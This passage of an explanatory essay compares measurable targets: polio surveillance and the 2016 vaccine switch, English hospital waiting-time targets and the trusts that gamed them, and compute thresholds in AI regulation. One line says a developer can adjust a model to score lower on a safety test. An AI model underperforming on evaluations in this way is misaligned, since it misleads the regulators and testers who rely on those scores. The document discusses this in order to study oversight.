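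VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) links the rise in Afghan cases to the Taliban's September 2024 ban on house-to-house vaccination. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Both explanations are plausible, but the ban can't explain the start of the rise. By the time the Taliban imposed it, WHO had already counted 18 Afghan cases in 2024, compared with 6 in all of 2023.

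### What zero reported cases can hide

Almost every unvaccinated person who caught smallpox developed an unmistakable rash. Most people who catch polio feel nothing or have what seems like a mild flu. Only about one in 200 infections with type 1 poliovirus causes paralysis, and with type 2 it is closer to one in 2,000.

If a fraction $p$ of infections causes paralysis and $n$ people are infected, the chance that nobody is paralysed is

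$$(1-p)^n$$

A village with 300 type 1 infections has about a 22% chance ($0.995^{300}$) of seeing no case at all. The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the outbreak.

| People infected | Chance of no paralysis, type 1 | Chance of no paralysis, type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 95% |
| 300 | 22% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 22% |

About 600 type 1 polio infections are needed for a 95% chance that at least one person is paralysed. If doctors report only half of the paralysed children, the chance that 300 type 1 infections produce no reported case rises from 22% to 47%. Even if only nine in ten smallpox infections caused a visible rash, the chance that five infections would all go unseen would be 1 in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to any rare failure, including one that testers look for in an AI system.

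The polio campaign therefore has to check how well it finds cases. Children sometimes become suddenly paralysed for reasons other than polio, and a country with working surveillance should find at least one such child a year for every 100,000 under 15. A country that reports no polio and almost no other paralysis is probably not looking hard enough. Passing this test makes a report of zero polio cases more credible, although a good national average can hide a district where nobody is looking for them.

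Nigeria had such districts. WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, after more than a year without a wild case. In August 2016 laboratories confirmed wild poliovirus in children from Borno, a state where the armed group Boko Haram kept health workers out of many areas. The virus's genes change by about 1% a year, so scientists can estimate how long ago two strains diverged. The closest known relative of the Borno virus dated from 2011, so the virus had been spreading undetected for about five years.

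Sewage sampling can find the virus even when nobody has been paralysed, because infected people shed it in their faeces. By autumn 2025, Karachi had reported no wild cases that year, but its sewage kept testing positive, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). In the same period, Pakistan and Afghanistan together had 28 cases and 443 positive samples. WHO's *Circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1* records that laboratories in Israel found related vaccine-derived viruses nine times between February and July 2025, with no paralysed patients. But a positive sample doesn't show how many people are infected, and the number of positives depends on where and how often staff collect samples. Villages without drains are hard to sample.

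A low polio count can be misleading, as 2026 showed. In May, when Afghanistan and Pakistan had reported only four cases between them, WHO's emergency committee warned that the decline did not prove vaccination was good enough to end transmission, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). By 11 August the world total was 18, compared with 21 at the same point in 2025, but it then tripled in less than four months.

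### The vaccine switch of 2016

The campaign's main tool, an oral vaccine, contains live but weakened poliovirus. It is cheap, can be given without a trained nurse, and produces immunity in the gut, which helps stop the virus from spreading. The weakened virus also passes from vaccinated children to others. It soon dies out where most children are immune, but where few are, it can circulate for many months and mutate until it causes paralysis again.

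Wild type 2 poliovirus had caused no known case since 1999, yet the type 2 part of the oral vaccine was still paralysing children. It had caused more than 97% of 686 cases from circulating vaccine-derived viruses since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). WHO's advisers decided to remove it everywhere at once, because a country that kept using it could have exported type 2 virus to neighbours whose children were no longer immune. Within about three weeks in April and May 2016, every country that used the oral vaccine switched to a version against types 1 and 3 only, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. Countries also introduced an injected vaccine, which protects children from type 2 paralysis but doesn't stop an infected child from shedding the virus, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*,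 so type 2 could still spread.

The switch was logistically impressive. *The Switch From Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (Bahl, Hasman and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a success in South-East Asia, where officials had tracked each country's preparations on dashboards. WHO and UNICEF staff, whose organizations helped run the campaign, wrote the paper and mainly judged whether countries had carried out the plan.

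The result was much worse when measured by the number of children paralysed. Forecasters had expected type 2 outbreaks to fall towards zero within four years, but *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020) reported that they were more numerous and more widespread than forecast. The only vaccine that could stop them contained live type 2 virus, and it started new outbreaks where too few children received it. A more stable version has been available since March 2021, but type 2 still paralysed 227 people in 2025, according to a count republished by SZÚ. One outbreak in Yemen has paralysed 452 children since 2021, according to allAfrica's *Countries in the Horn of Africa and Yemen Recommit* (2026).

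In 2024 outside experts commissioned by GPEI called the switch "an unqualified failure" in a draft report. They counted more than 3,300 children paralysed by type 2 since 2016 and over $1.3 billion spent fighting the outbreaks. Some of these children would have been paralysed even without the switch, because the old vaccine was causing about 70 type 2 cases a year. But 3,300 in eight years is about 400 a year, more than five times as many.

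The switch also showed that the endpoint was ambiguous. In 1988, zero wild cases and zero paralysed children had seemed to be the same goal. By 2025, vaccine-derived viruses were paralysing almost five times as many people as wild ones, so a programme that counted only wild cases would have missed most of the paralysis.

### Why the same endpoint gave different results

Polio eradication did not fail for lack of money. International aid for smallpox eradication averaged $8 million a year, according to the abstract of the 1977 paper *Smallpox eradication*. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) put the cost of its 2022–2029 strategy at $6.9 billion, or about $860 million a year, more than ten times as much even after adjusting for inflation.

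The vaccines also differ. One dose of smallpox vaccine gave years of protection and left a scar, so an inspector could check a vaccinator's work long afterwards. Polio vaccine leaves no lasting mark, and children need several doses. Researchers estimated that in parts of northern India, a dose of the older oral vaccine protected only about one child in ten against type 1 poliovirus.

Conflict has badly damaged the polio campaign. Militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators and their police guards, including two officers in November 2026. WHO estimates that vaccinators cannot reach about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where Pakistan's transmission is most intense. But smallpox teams also worked through wars, in Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Horn of Africa. They could succeed with less access because they only needed to reach the people around each known outbreak, usually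 once. Polio vaccinators can't see most outbreaks, so they have to reach nearly every child repeatedly.

Eradication is possible even when many infections are hidden. India recorded its last wild polio case in January 2011, after years of campaigns that each reached well over 100 million children, and the world has eradicated wild types 2 and 3. But hidden infections make eradication slower and more expensive, and they allow the people running a programme to believe it is nearly finished when it isn't. The smallpox and polio programmes had the same endpoint, so its clarity cannot explain why the smallpox programme took a decade and the polio programme has taken almost four. Much of the difference is probably due to how visible failures are, though two programmes are too few to separate this from the effects of the vaccines and of conflict.

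## Hospital waiting-time targets in England: a test with a comparison group

Hospital waiting times allow a better test than smallpox and polio because England enforced strict targets in the early 2000s, while Scotland and Wales at first did not. The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients across the United Kingdom free of charge. The government in London set health policy for the whole country until 1999, when Scotland and Wales took charge of their own services. In 2000, after years of public anger about long waits, the UK government announced waiting-time targets for England alone. Researchers can use Scotland and Wales to estimate what would have happened in England without the targets.

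### The targets and the penalties

Researchers have studied three of the targets closely:

- For planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, the longest permitted wait for a hospital bed was 18 months in March 2001. The limit then fell in steps to six months by December 2005.
- From December 2004, emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010.
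- Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS trust, an organization that runs hospitals or an ambulance service. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs, while trusts that did well gained more freedom and could keep some of their surpluses. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this regime "targets and terror".

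The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts still reached only 40% of urgent calls in time. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reported reaching nearly 70% in time by the end of the year. The target had not changed, so the penalties probably caused the improvement in reported times.

Scotland also had a written limit on waits for planned treatment, initially 12 months, which was at first stricter than England's. But Scotland did not publish each hospital's waiting times or punish managers for missing the limit. Comparing the two countries therefore tests the effect of enforcing a target rather than merely announcing one.

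### England against Scotland

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared hospital admission records from England and Scotland between April 1997 and March 2004. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits. This removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

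Nine in ten patients who joined the list in a given year waited no longer than the number of days shown in the table. The waits are calculated from Propper and colleagues' regression results.

| Year of joining the list | English limit (months) | Scottish limit (months) | English wait (days) | Scottish wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 18 | 12 | 290 | 177 |
| 1998–99 | 18 | 12 | 253 | 156 |
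| 1999–2000 | 18 | 12 | 251 | 172 |
| 2000–01 | 18 | 12 | 256 | 186 |
| 2001–02 | 15 | 12 | 270 | 190 |
| 2002–03 | 12 | 12 | 259 | 214 |
| 2003–04 | 9 | 9 | 217 | 214 |

Propper and colleagues left out 1999–2000 because control of the health services changed hands that year. Between the two years before and the four years after, the English figure fell by about 21 days and the Scottish figure rose by about 34, giving an estimated effect of 55 days. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, or about 14% of the English average before the targets. The median wait did not change significantly.

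Most of the 55 days comes from longer waits in Scotland, so the estimate is right only if English waits would also have grown without the targets. That is plausible, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar trend. A more serious problem is that the gap between England and Scotland was already narrowing before 2000, which suggests that the targets' effect was smaller than 55 days. There is still good evidence that the targets had an effect, because the gap closed fastest after 2002, when the English limit fell to 12 and then 9 months and began to affect many more patients.

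Extra money does not seem to explain the result, since the estimates grew slightly when the researchers adjusted for health spending and staffing. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, so they did not shorten waits simply by turning people away.

The researchers then compared English hospitals with one another. For each additional percentage point of its waiting list that was about to exceed the limit, a hospital admitted just under 1% more patients in the next quarter. It also suspended about 2% more patients from the list and removed nearly 3% more. A hospital could suspend a patient who was unfit for surgery or unable to attend, and the suspended time did not count towards the limit. Some of the suspensions and removals probably kept the list accurate, and others were probably gaming.

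Propper and colleagues counted the whole time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so suspensions could not have created the improvement they measured. They also found no sign of worse care. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a base of about 1.7%. But these records cover only admitted patients, so they would miss anyone who came off the list and was never treated.

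Wales offers a second comparison. According to *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), England and Wales had similar policies, hospitals and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in how they treated hospitals that failed. In March 2003, official figures showed that almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a first planned admission, compared with 16% of patients on the list in Wales and 10% in Scotland.

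### The four-hour rule and deaths

The four-hour rule applied to every English emergency department at once, and no systematic records of waits exist from before it began. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, therefore had to find a comparison within the English data. They examined 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found that unusually many patients left just before the four-hour mark. Data from a major American hospital showed no such cluster.

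To estimate how long patients would have waited without the rule, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients who left in each ten-minute interval. They left out the data from 180 to 400 minutes, where the rule might have changed behaviour, and used the rest to extend the curve across the gap. Compared with the curve, the number of extra patients who left just before four hours matched the shortfall just after. By this estimate, the rule cut waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Patients whose departure it moved from after the four-hour mark to before it left 59 minutes earlier on average.

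Estimating the effect on deaths was harder because patients who need more than four hours tend to be sicker. Moving them earlier changes the mix of patients who leave before the four-hour mark, even if it doesn't improve their health. Suppose 900 patients with a 2% risk of death would have left in the last hour before the mark anyway, and the target adds 100 who would have stayed longer and had a 4% risk. If the target had no effect on health, 22 of the 1,000 would die. If only 19 die, the target has prevented three deaths, a reduction of about 14%.

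Gruber and colleagues also found that deaths among the affected patients fell by 14% within 30 days and by 3% within a year. They assumed that the patients whom staff hurried were typical of those who would have stayed beyond four hours. They tested this with characteristics that the rule could not change, such as age, and found little difference. They also assumed that staff did not neglect patients outside the 180-to-400-minute range to hurry those within it. They offer evidence for this, but the mortality estimate is still less secure than one from a comparison between countries.

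The rule also distorted medical decisions. Hospitals admitted more patients to wards because an admission stopped the clock, and many of the extra patients seem to have received little treatment there. This raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The extra admissions probably do not explain the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most among the groups whose waits fell most, whether or not their admissions had risen, though the researchers wrote in VoxEU that this pattern was not causal evidence. A later study of more than five million English patients also linked delay to death, with one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

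### How trusts gamed the targets

Ambulance response times also clustered just below the limit, but for a worse reason. The government's health inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls normally declines gradually with each extra minute of response time, but Bevan and Hood show that in some records the corrections produced a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it.

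A cluster of recorded waits below a limit can therefore mean that staff worked faster or that somebody changed the records. Gruber and colleagues checked for altered records by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait. If staff record times honestly, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, whereas invented times tend to favour some digits. They concluded that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be false. Records from the rule's early years seem less reliable. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said that they had, though some may have misremembered.

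Ambulance trusts had more ways to reclassify their work than emergency departments did. They decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from less than 10% to more than 50% across trusts. They also started timing responses at different points. Some emergency departments delayed a patient's official arrival by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. Other hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while officials were measuring performance.

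Elsewhere the harm came from neglecting work that the target left out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. One large hospital met its waiting-time limit for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The best-known scandal of the period, at Stafford Hospital, involved neglect on a much larger scale. Between 2005 and 2009, staff left many patients without food, water or help with washing. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the trust's leaders had put national waiting targets, balanced budgets and their application for greater independence ahead of acceptable care. Staff told the inquiry that emergency nurses feared losing their jobs if they broke the four-hour rule. The trust had also cut staff to save money, so the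 targets were only part of the cause. Propper and colleagues used national death rates, which would not reveal a single failing hospital.

Bevan and Hood blame much of the gaming on what they call an "audit hole". Trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, and nobody checked those data systematically. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found errors in at least one waiting-time measure at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets but adding an independent auditor for performance data, more in-person visits, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when.

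Audit cannot fix a measure that has little to do with health. The four-hour rule could save lives despite the distortions because faster decisions help some patients, whereas changing an entry in an ambulance log helps nobody. Relabelling also remains a problem. In January 2026 Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said that much of the recent fall in the waiting list probably came from causes other than extra treatment, such as "data cleaning", according to The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*.

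### The four-hour target in 2026

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, but was back at 23% by March 2026. England has not met the standard of 95% within four hours since July 2015. The government set an interim target of 78% for March 2026, and hospitals reached 77.1%, their best result since July 2021, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak*. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* reports that in January the figure was 72.5% and a record 71,517 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed after doctors decided to admit them. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found in September that improvements were smaller and slower than hoped, according to Healthcare Today's *Few improvements in A&E*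 (2026).

Hospitals mainly lack space. A patient who needs a bed has to stay in the emergency department until a ward has one free. NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* reports that 94.9% of adult acute beds were occupied in September 2026, which would leave about 25 free beds in a hospital with 500. On an average day, 13,647 patients were well enough to leave but still in hospital. Demand has also grown. More than 2.5 million people came to emergency departments in October, the most in any month, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*.

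Fines for missing the target added no beds and took money from hospitals that were already short of it. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the weekly standard paid $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment it received for treating one. A report that several hospitals commissioned found that by 2015 fines across all targets equalled about a third of the average hospital's deficit. Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the long decline, but hospitals kept meeting the standard for years after the star ratings ended in 2005. The early success also came while NHS budgets were growing quickly. The target probably helped hospitals make better use of new resources but could do much less once demand outgrew those resources.

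### What the results can say about research

English hospitals already knew how to treat the people on their waiting lists, but they needed to treat more of them, in a better order and with less delay between steps. Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets succeeded partly because staff agreed that waits were too long, the government announced the schedule years ahead, and money was available. Those conditions would help a research programme too, but scientists would still have to work out which experiment to try. The targets shortened the average wait by 14%, which is weak evidence that a deadline can produce a discovery.

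Hospitals also repeat the same work thousands of times a year, so managers can see within months whether a change has helped. Researchers looking for a way to control a powerful AI system may work for years before they learn whether an approach was sound. The hospital evidence applies more directly to routine safety work with a known method, such as running an agreed set of tests on every new model. For that work, the ambulance records are a good reason not to let a company score its own results.

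## Compute thresholds in AI law: a proxy for risk

AI developers already tell regulators how many operations they use to train a model, a figure called training compute. The European Union, California and New York use it to decide which models or companies have extra safety duties. Their laws use training compute as a proxy for risk because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, especially before it is trained.

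### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict the next one (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, training compute is therefore roughly

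$$C \approx 6ND$$

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

That is almost four times the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and a little over a third of the usual American one, $10^{26}$.

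Training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips used and how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs $1.9\times10^{20}$ operations. Chips in a large training run usually reach around 40% of their top speed, so 10,000 of them would need about 13 weeks to reach $10^{25}$ operations. The owner of a data centre can make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the model.

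The first formula needs care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, well under the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 18 times as high, well over the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method of measurement. The details matter for a model near a threshold, but Heim and Koessler think they matter little while the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year.

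### Why lawmakers chose compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. A company about to rent thousands of chips has to work out its training compute in advance to set a budget, so a regulator can demand protection against theft before training starts.

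Training compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer can adjust a model to score lower on a particular test, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. The threshold spares most universities and small companies because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for $10^{25}$ operations and $70 million for $10^{26}$, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

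For years, compute also tracked capability. Researchers found "scaling laws", regular relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. According to Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and GPT-4 was far more capable.

The main rules are as follows.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
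| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
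| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$, with further duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | $10^{26}$ and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

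Illinois legislators used the same approach in SB 315. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that earlier proposals in Illinois and New York would also have required companies to undergo yearly outside audits.

Crossing the European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for danger on a large scale. The developer can try to show that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

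### Filter, cap or measure of success

All these laws use training compute as a filter. The regulator uses this easy first check to pick out a few models, then examines them with tests that take more work but provide more information. Europe's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as a filter and, apart from a few precautions, shouldn't determine which safety measures a developer must take.

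A treaty could use the same number as a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would lead to human extinction if it were built with anything like current methods. The cap would have ruled out two well-known open models, DeepSeek-R1 at about $4\times10^{24}$ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5\times10^{24}$.

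To prevent secret training, the coalition would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations but 18 days to reach $10^{22}$. The chip limit would therefore be much better at preventing secret violations of the ban, at $10^{24}$, than of the lower threshold, at $10^{22}$.

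Better training methods weaken a cap because developers can get more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms. That is probably the hardest part of their treaty to verify, because inspectors can't observe a researcher's ideas as easily as they can count chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should revise the cap when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. This could keep the cap in line with known abilities, but the panel would always act after somebody had found the better method.

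Training compute would be a poor measure of success. If no company trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations next year, the reason might be caution, a shortage of chips, or a new method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could add up ODP tonnes because a tonne of CFC-12 does the same harm to the ozone layer regardless of who releases it or when, whereas $10^{25}$ operations yield more capability each year.

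### Hooker's criticism and the evidence since

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objected that no government had explained why it chose $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$. Larger models pose some extra risks, such as repeating private information from their training data, but these risks emerge in models far below either threshold. Hooker also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is set at the right level. Many small models now outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters.

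That comparison exaggerates the problem because it counts parameters rather than compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the $6ND$ formula, the small model, released seven months after Falcon, took about a fifth as much compute to train. That fivefold reduction is still large, but it is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in parameters.

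Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute and risk were connected only through this chain, the correlation between them would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. That is too weak to judge how dangerous a particular model is, but it can be enough to choose which models to examine first. Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than it seems, because they defend compute as a filter, while Hooker mostly attacks it as a measure of risk.

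Since then the technology has moved in the direction Hooker described. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued for thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But in 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about five months earlier. OpenAI had found it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by building a larger one. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

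Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, has since made this advice outdated. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had spent about as much computation on this stage for Grok 4 as on the first, so a rule that counted only the first stage would have missed about half the total. California's law counts later stages too, and the European Act's explanatory text recommends doing so.

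Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each problem. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle, with the same training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. A government could count computation during use as well, but the total would then depend on what each customer did with the model. Ord doubts, though, that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation without a lot of further research.

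It is also hard to tell how well compute tracks capability among the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers do not publish compute figures and outsiders have little basis for estimating them. Regulators know only slightly more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the European nor the American rules included an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a dishonest owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

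These findings weaken the case for using compute to rank models more than the case for using it as a filter. GPT-5 almost certainly took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, so it would have met the European threshold even though it took fewer than GPT-4.5. A threshold of $10^{26}$ is riskier because a leading model could plausibly fall below it. DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the best American models in January 2025, fell below both thresholds.

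### How quickly a threshold erodes

If training methods become $g$ times as efficient each year, a capability that needs $10^{25}$ operations today will need $10^{25}/g^t$ after $t$ years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $5.9\times10^{24}$ | $3.5\times10^{24}$ | $2.0\times10^{24}$ |
| 3 times | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | $3.7\times10^{23}$ |
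| 4 times | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | $6.3\times10^{23}$ | $1.6\times10^{23}$ |
| 6 times | $1.7\times10^{24}$ | $2.8\times10^{23}$ | $4.6\times10^{22}$ |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The lowest comes from a 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in January 2025, and some later estimates reach six.

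Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the chip cost of a capability from $7 million to about $100,000 in three years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) favours using compute in regulation, but warns that such progress would weaken many of the mechanisms it discusses.

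The calculation may overstate the danger from small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains come from methods that help very large training runs much more than small ones. If they are right, dividing by three each year does not show that a small laboratory will soon match today's leading models.

Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, predicts 165 models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, 81 of them above $10^{26}$. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a handful above the lower threshold and none that developers had officially reported above the higher one. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to catch some dangerous models and too low to keep the regulator's workload manageable, and lowering it to catch those models would increase the workload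 further.

### Has the proxy distorted the goal?

Companies have redesigned chips to stay within a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with a version of the A100 whose connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it outside the rule. It later sold a similarly modified H100, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. The government rewrote the rule in October 2023 to cover both modified chips.

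Showing that a developer has kept a training run small to avoid a law is much harder. DeepSeek's models fell below $10^{25}$ operations, but the company had few chips and good commercial reasons to economize. A cluster of models just below a threshold would suggest avoidance, much as a cluster of waits just under four hours revealed the effect of England's target for emergency departments. But estimates of a closed model's training compute can be wrong by several times, which would make any cluster harder to see. So far, the leading companies probably have little reason to hold back, because the paperwork costs much less than a weaker model would. A smaller company has more to gain from staying below a threshold if its next model would barely cross it.

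Developers might also lower the count without giving up capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. If the large model took $10^{26}$ operations and the small one $2\times10^{24}$, the small one may have much of the large one's skill while appearing to have needed a fiftieth of the compute. Hooker thinks vague definitions of what counts as training compute make compute thresholds an example of Goodhart's law. The European Act's explanatory text includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, which partly addresses this, but a developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model.

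In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly that the American government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so compute "steadily became the objective". The 2023 order cited biological weapons and cyberattacks as concerns but covered models according to the size of their training runs. Officials could count operations and inspect chip shipments, and in Gupta and Reddie's view they came to treat whatever they could count as the risk. They point out that such rules miss weapons like those used by Ukraine's army, which run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on cheap portable hardware.

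The Ukrainian example is a weaker objection to laws such as SB 53 than it appears, because SB 53 was written for general-purpose models and left military targeting to other rules. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI regulation shouldn't depend on compute. Gupta and Reddie are more convincing about politics. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export rules that restricted models by training compute, and within four months a new administration announced that it would withdraw them. It cited the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy, but did not discuss the misuse that the rules were supposed to prevent. A better definition of the harm might not have saved the rules, but it would have given critics a standard for judging the government's decision.

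A threshold can also create false confidence. California Governor Gavin Newsom gave this reason in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the $10^{26}$ threshold but mainly requires companies to disclose information.

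### Revising or replacing the number

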